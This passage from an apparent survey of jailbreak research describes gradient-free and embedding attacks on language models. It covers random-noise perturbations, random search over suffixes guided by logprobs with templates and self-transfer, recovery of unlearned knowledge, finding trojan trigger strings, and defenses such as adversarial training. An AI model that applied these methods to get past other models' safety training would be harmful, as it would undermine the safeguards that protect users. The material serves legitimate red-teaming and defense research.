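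Beyer and colleagues tested the trade-off between optimization and sampling on five token attacks, including GCG. They sampled many responses to the intermediate prompts from each run. Moving compute from optimization to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same number of FLOPs, or cut the FLOPs needed for the same success rate by a factor of up to 100. Many of the optimization methods barely changed how harmful the responses were. Prompts from early in a run could sometimes produce harmful responses, but the usual evaluation doesn't detect this because it samples only one response at the end.

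### Random noise instead of optimization

If repeated attempts account for so much of the success, an attack might not need gradients. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the embeddings of the request, generate a response, and repeat with fresh noise until a response is harmful. They tested six open-weight models on JailbreakBench, a standard set of 100 requests. The table shows the share of requests on which each method succeeded.

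| Model | No attack | Optimized embeddings | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13% | 95% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | 100% |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| Average | 48% | 81% | 100% |

The averages include two models that comply with nearly every request even without an attack. Excluding them, the average is 23% with no attack and 79% with optimized embeddings.

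The comparison overstates the advantage of noise. Every other method had 20 runs per request, but noise was given more when those failed. On the Qwen model, it broke 93% of requests within 20 runs and took up to 160 for the rest. With a strict limit of 20, its average success rate would be 98.8%, still far ahead of the others. The optimized attack also seems to have been a weak version. It did worse than no attack on Mistral, whereas Schwinn and colleagues reached 100% on a Mistral model using their own code and a different set of requests.

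Noise likely succeeds in part because it produces varied responses. Dubey and colleagues observed that all 20 runs of an optimized attack usually gave the same kind of response, so repeating it gained little. Each new draw of noise changes the input, and although many of the responses are nonsense or in another language, one harmful response is enough. The requests on which only noise succeeded varied widely in severity. Of the eight combinations of model and request that the paper tabulates, seven concern personal medical or investment advice. But Dubey and colleagues also name a request about harassing a coworker and one about a school shooting, and report that every other method failed on both with all six models.

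### Recovering unlearned knowledge

Unlearning is training that aims to make a model forget a chosen subject. Schwinn and colleagues used the embedding attack to test whether unlearning had actually removed the knowledge. They mainly tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They wrote 55 questions with GPT-4's help and counted a response as correct if it contained the right keyword. The target openings were phrased as agreement to answer but did not contain the answer.

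| Model and method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Original model, one response | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one response | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 sampled responses | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, embedding attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned model, attack and sampling together | 38.2% |

The attack appears to restore nearly all of the lost knowledge, but the original model had one chance per question and the attacked model had up to 3,200. Schwinn and colleagues checked the text decoded from each of the model's 32 layers at each of 100 iterations. A fair comparison would give the original model as many chances. Repeated sampling without any attack came within about two questions of the attack's score, which is good evidence by itself that the training had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

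The attack tended to work less well when it had more freedom to fit its target. Universal perturbations, which are optimized over many prompts, worked better than perturbations optimized for a single prompt, and one extra vector worked at least as well as 20. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. An attack with many adjustable numbers can make the model produce the target opening without making it more likely to give the rest of the answer.

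A perturbation contains thousands of numbers, so it could in principle contain an answer rather than draw it out of the model. This is unlikely because the optimization uses target openings, not the answers. Transfer to new questions is stronger evidence. A universal perturbation optimized on a quarter of the questions got 12 of the other 42 right (28.6%), and it can't have stored answers to questions that weren't used in the optimization. It may only have steered the model back to the subject of Harry Potter, but the model must still have known the names. The size of the effect is uncertain because 28.6% was the best result from several configurations, and others scored as low as 7.1%. With thousands of chances per question, some keywords could also appear by luck. Running the same attack on a model that wasn't trained on the books would show how many do.

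The evidence from TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, is harder to interpret. Researchers teach a model facts about these authors, then train it to forget some of those facts. Schwinn and colleagues scored the responses with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a response shares with the correct answer. The attack raised the score from 0.28 to 0.49–0.53 for one unlearning method and from 0.26 to 0.51–0.54 for another. Perturbations optimized on other questions reached 0.52.

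But a response can share words with the correct answer without containing the fact. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) found a related problem in TOFU's multiple-choice questions. A Gemma model that had never learned about TOFU's fictional authors answered more than 60% of the questions correctly, because the wording gave the answers away. The ROUGE scores would need a similar control, such as an attack on a Llama 2 model that had never learned about the fictional authors.

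The same doubt applies to a smaller experiment on training data. Schwinn and colleagues optimized a perturbation to make Llama 3 continue sentences from the first Harry Potter book. On sentences not used in the optimization, the ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.22, but some of that gain could come from imitating the book's style.

### Training against embedding attacks

Developers can also use embedding attacks to make models safer. In adversarial training, each update first searches for a perturbation δ that makes the model comply, then changes the weights θ so that the model refuses anyway:

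min over θ of the average over requests x of [ max over δ of L_refuse(θ, x + δ) ].

Here L_refuse is the negative log-probability of a refusal. A further term on harmless requests keeps the model from refusing everything. Training must repeat the inner search as the weights change. GCG is too slow for this, but an attack that needs only a few gradient steps is fast enough. Xhonneux and colleagues, including Schwinn, proposed this approach in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024). Schwinn and Geisler cite it as an example of one of the few reliable ways to make models more robust. Schwinn and colleagues also cite work by Casper and colleagues in which training against continuous perturbations improved robustness to kinds of attack not used in training.

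In theory, adversarial training on embedding perturbations should also protect against token attacks. Every token has an embedding, so a model that refused under all perturbations would also refuse with any suffix. But the training covers only the perturbations that its inner search finds, usually within a set distance of the request's embeddings, and a suffix of real tokens may lie far outside that region.

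Easley and Farquhar tested a related defense, LIRA, against both kinds of attack. LIRA trains a model to represent a harmful request in the same way as a similar request that it would refuse. The adversarial version, AdLIRA, alternates between training the first third of the layers to find new internal representations that produce harmful responses and training the middle third to neutralize them. It searches inside the model rather than in the input embeddings.

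Easley and Farquhar had to weaken the embedding attack before they could compare defenses. They set every gradient entry below a small threshold to zero, and report that without this rule the attack nearly always succeeded against every defense. They also varied the share of embedding dimensions that the attacker could change, but the threshold was the essential restriction. Limiting how far the embeddings could move would have helped little, because successful attacks left their length and direction almost unchanged. These are the results on Gemma 2 9B when the attacker could change all dimensions.

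| Defense | Embedding attack | PEZ (token attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 95.3% | 57.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% |

AdLIRA reduces the success rate of PEZ, the token attack, to 1.5%, but half of the embedding attacks still succeed. Circuit breakers reduce the success of PEZ by more than half but hardly affect the embedding attack. A model can thus gain considerable protection against text attacks without being robust in embedding space. However, PEZ is weaker than GCG, so GCG may succeed more often against AdLIRA, even though PEZ had 60 tokens and ten tries per request here.

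Training against token attacks gives narrower protection. The circuit-breaker paper evaluates R2D2, a Mistral-based model trained against GCG. GCG succeeded against R2D2 7.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the standard Mistral model. But the original, weaker embedding attack still succeeded against R2D2 46.3% of the time, and jailbreaks written by another language model succeeded 68.7% of the time.

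None of these defenses secures a model whose weights are public. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that LIRA does not stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model, and anyone who can feed vectors into an open-weight model can usually fine-tune it too.

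## Random search guided by output probabilities

Unlike an embedding attack, random search needs only an interface that accepts text and returns logprobs. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) combined random search with handwritten prompt templates and used it against open-weight and commercial models.

### One step of random search

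The prompt has three parts: a template, the request and a suffix that starts out 25 tokens long. The template contains instructions for how the model should begin and organize its response, and it stays the same for every request. The attacker chooses a token that a compliant response would start with, usually an affirmative word.

1. The search picks a random place in the suffix and replaces a few neighboring tokens with random ones.
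2. It sends the new prompt to the model and reads the logprob of the chosen token as the first token of the response.
3. If the logprob has risen, it keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the old suffix.

Suppose a change raises the chosen token's logprob from −6 to −4. Its probability rises from e⁻⁶, about 0.25%, to e⁻⁴, about 1.8%. The model will still nearly always begin with a different token, but the chosen one is now about seven times as likely, and the next step of the search builds on that change.

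This score is the negative of the target loss for a one-token target. Zou and colleagues had rejected such a short target as too permissive, but the template makes it workable by specifying what should follow the first word. Even so, with suffixes of around 60 tokens, Andriushchenko and colleagues often saw a model begin with the right word and then answer an unrelated request. Longer suffixes also tended to reach worse logprobs, although they gave the search more tokens to adjust. In a test on Gemma 7B, 25 tokens was close to the best length.

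The search computes no gradients, so it doesn't have to store every layer's intermediate results for a backward pass. Each step takes one forward pass, while a default GCG step takes 512 to evaluate its candidates. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 steps and up to ten restarts, or 100,000 forward passes at most. However, the steps must run one after another because each depends on whether the last change was kept. Running 4,000 steps against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 20.9 minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

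### Self-transfer

Most runs were much shorter because they used self-transfer. The attacker first runs the search on a request for which the attack succeeds easily, then uses the resulting suffix as the starting point for harder requests to the same model. Sometimes the suffix works on the new request unchanged. If it doesn't, it is still usually a better starting point than an arbitrary suffix.

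With self-transfer, most requests needed fewer than 200 steps, and fewer than 10% needed 4,000. At the speed measured on Llama 3, 200 steps take about a minute and use fewer forward passes than a single step of GCG. These figures exclude the search for the first suffix, which an attacker with many requests has to run only once.

### Template, search and starting point

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 50 requests. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. They allowed restarts and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about models sold now.

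| Model | Template alone | Template and search | Template, search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |

On Llama 2, the search and the starting point from self-transfer each account for half of the successes, while on Llama 3 the search succeeded without self-transfer. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone reached a 100% success rate, partly because the researchers had written it against this model, adding rules one at a time to raise that rate.

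None of the experiments ran the search without a template, but the GPT-4o results suggest that it would do poorly. The standard template scored 0% on GPT-4o, and adding the search hardly helped. A template rewritten for GPT-4o scored 72%, and adding the search and self-transfer raised this to 100%. Random changes to a suffix seem to work only once the template has brought the model fairly close to complying.

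R2D2, the Mistral-based model trained against GCG, is a clearer example of the same thing. The standard template scored 8%, and adding both search and self-transfer raised this only to 12%. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse requests followed by an adversarial suffix, so they switched to a template containing an example of a harmful answer for the model to imitate. This template scored 90% without search and 100% with it. It scored 0% on Llama 2, so it was not stronger in general. Training against GCG had protected R2D2 from prompts that looked like GCG's, but a person could get around that protection by changing the prompt's layout.

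Judging errors probably don't explain the high rates. For ten models on which GPT-4 judged the full attack 100% successful, a second language model also gave 100%, a search for refusal phrases gave 90% to 98%, and a trained classifier gave 86% to 98%. Templates can still cause some errors. Claude 2.1 sometimes copied the template's outline without filling it in, and GPT-4 gave some of these empty responses a perfect 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues also concede that a response with a perfect score may be of no use to an attacker. With only 50 requests, a measured success rate of 100% is also compatible with a true rate of about 94%.

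### Is random search better than GCG?

The paper lists GCG at 54% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, against 100% for the full attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues took the 54% from an earlier paper by Chao and colleagues, who ran GCG without the template or a starting suffix from an easier request. The figures for the larger Llama 2 models, 30% and 38%, come from HarmBench, which uses different requests and a different judge. Random search with the template but without self-transfer scored 50%, slightly less than GCG without the template. The paper doesn't include a fair test, which would give GCG the same template and starting suffixes.

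The equal-compute benchmark in *Claudini* tests random search without the template, the prepared starting suffixes or the first-token goal, and requires the target model to output ten random tokens. Random search had an average loss of 12.33, compared with 4.43 for GCG, and did worse than GCG on all five models. On Llama 2 its loss was 9.82, only slightly below the 10.4 that uniform guessing would give.

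Both methods could test roughly 300,000 candidates within the budget, so the difference lies mostly in which candidates they tested. GCG draws its swaps from a shortlist chosen using the gradient, whereas random search draws from the whole vocabulary. The gradient evidently helped a great deal on this task, even though it may be only a loose filter. The other three gradient-free methods in the benchmark also did badly, with average losses from 10.51 to 15.73. One of them, the newer search method from *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026), scored 13.01.

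Random search is a much weaker optimizer than GCG. The attack is strong because its other parts make the optimization easy. The search has to promote one likely token instead of ten arbitrary ones, the template already pushes the model towards complying, and the search starts from a suffix that has worked before. The benchmark removes all of these at once, so it can't show which matters most. The search still matters, since the template alone never succeeded on Llama 2 or Llama 3.

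An attacker who has the weights could use the same template with a better optimizer. Without the weights, an attacker can use GCG only through transfer from another model. Random search could run directly on GPT-4 Turbo, where it and self-transfer together raised the success rate from 28% to 96%.

### Searching a few dozen tokens

Narrowing the choice of tokens also makes the problem easier, and Andriushchenko and colleagues used this approach to win a 2024 trojan detection competition. The organizers had tampered with the safety training of five Llama 2 models so that each had a trojan, a secret string of 5 to 15 tokens that makes the model comply with any harmful request. Contestants had to find the strings, given the models, a set of requests and a reward model that gives lower scores to more harmful responses.

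Llama 2's vocabulary in the competition had 32,001 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. But the five models came from the same base model and had started with identical embedding tables. A token in a model's secret string would have appeared unusually often during that model's training, so its embedding should have moved further than most. To find candidates for one model, Andriushchenko and colleagues

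- measured, for every token, the distance between its embedding in this model and its embedding in one of the others,
- kept the tokens with the largest distances, 1,000 of them in most cases,
- did the same with each of the other three models, and kept only the tokens that appeared in all four lists.

This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 candidates there are about 900 million five-token strings, few enough for a random search that scored strings by their average reward.

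The reward totals over the five models were 12.66 without any string, −30.22 with the strings that random search found, and −37.48 with the true ones. The runner-up was close behind at −29.21, and the submitted entry also used gradients for some of the models. Even without gradients, the method needs the weights to compare the embeddings. Still, the result shows how far a crude search can get when something else has already ruled out nearly all of the options.

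### Access to logprobs

In December 2023, OpenAI's API began returning logprobs for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. This limit hardly hindered the attack because the template could usually bring the chosen token into the top 20.

Noise was a bigger problem. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off and a fixed seed, and still got varying logprobs. Suppose a change to the suffix raises the logprob from −5.0 to −4.8, but each reading can be off by 0.3. The old suffix may read −4.7 and the new one −5.1, so the search discards an improvement. If the search stores a reading that is too high as the value to beat, better suffixes may then fail to reach it. Averaging several readings would help, but halving the noise takes four times as many queries. The search still succeeded on most requests.

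Since then, the main commercial models have largely stopped returning logprobs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* lists them as unsupported for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. For the preceding models, *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprobs parameter unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can do that with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Anthropic did not offer logprobs in 2024 either. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface that lets developers use Claude through OpenAI's software ignores requests for logprobs. The evidence on Google is less official and comes from its developer forum, where J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A reply said this was intended for all 3.X models but did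 not cover Gemini 4.

An attacker therefore can't run this search directly on OpenAI's newest models or on Claude. It still works on open-weight models, whose users can read every probability. Even if reasoning models returned logprobs again, the attack might not work on them. The first token of the answer comes after a long chain of reasoning that can differ from run to run, which would probably make its logprob even noisier.

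A model that withholds logprobs can still be attacked with suffixes found on another model. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried suffixes from GPT-4 on Claude models. On Claude 3 Sonnet, with one attempt per request, the template succeeded 2% of the time alone and 86% with a transferred suffix. On Claude 2.0, the suffix did not help. With the template's rules in the system prompt, where developers place standing instructions, the success rate was 92% without the suffix and 90% with it. Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus resisted every transferred suffix, even with 100 attempts per request.

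### The case for adaptive testing

Andriushchenko and colleagues call an attack adaptive if it is designed for the particular defense it targets. They argue that testing with a fixed set of attacks, even a large one like HarmBench's, can make a model look much safer than it is. R2D2 is their clearest example. The best attack in HarmBench had succeeded on 61% of requests, and GCG on 6%, before the new template reached 90% on its own. Other models were vulnerable to different methods, and no single method worked well on every model. Anthropic's interface let users write the beginning of Claude's response. Combined with the template, this succeeded on every request without any search, although Claude 2.1 took up to 100 attempts and produced many of the judge's false positives.

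The argument is sound for testing claims of robustness, because one successful attack refutes such a claim no matter how much it was tailored to the model. Adaptive results are less useful for ranking models. The attack success rate reaches 100% on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, but a template was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Llama 2 required the full attack. A low rate is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that the model is robust or that the tester failed to find an attack that works.

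*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) later supported the case for adaptive attacks by using them to get past a range of defenses against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in input data. AI agents can also tailor attacks, and *Claudini* proposes that every new defense should at least withstand the attacks an agent develops against it.
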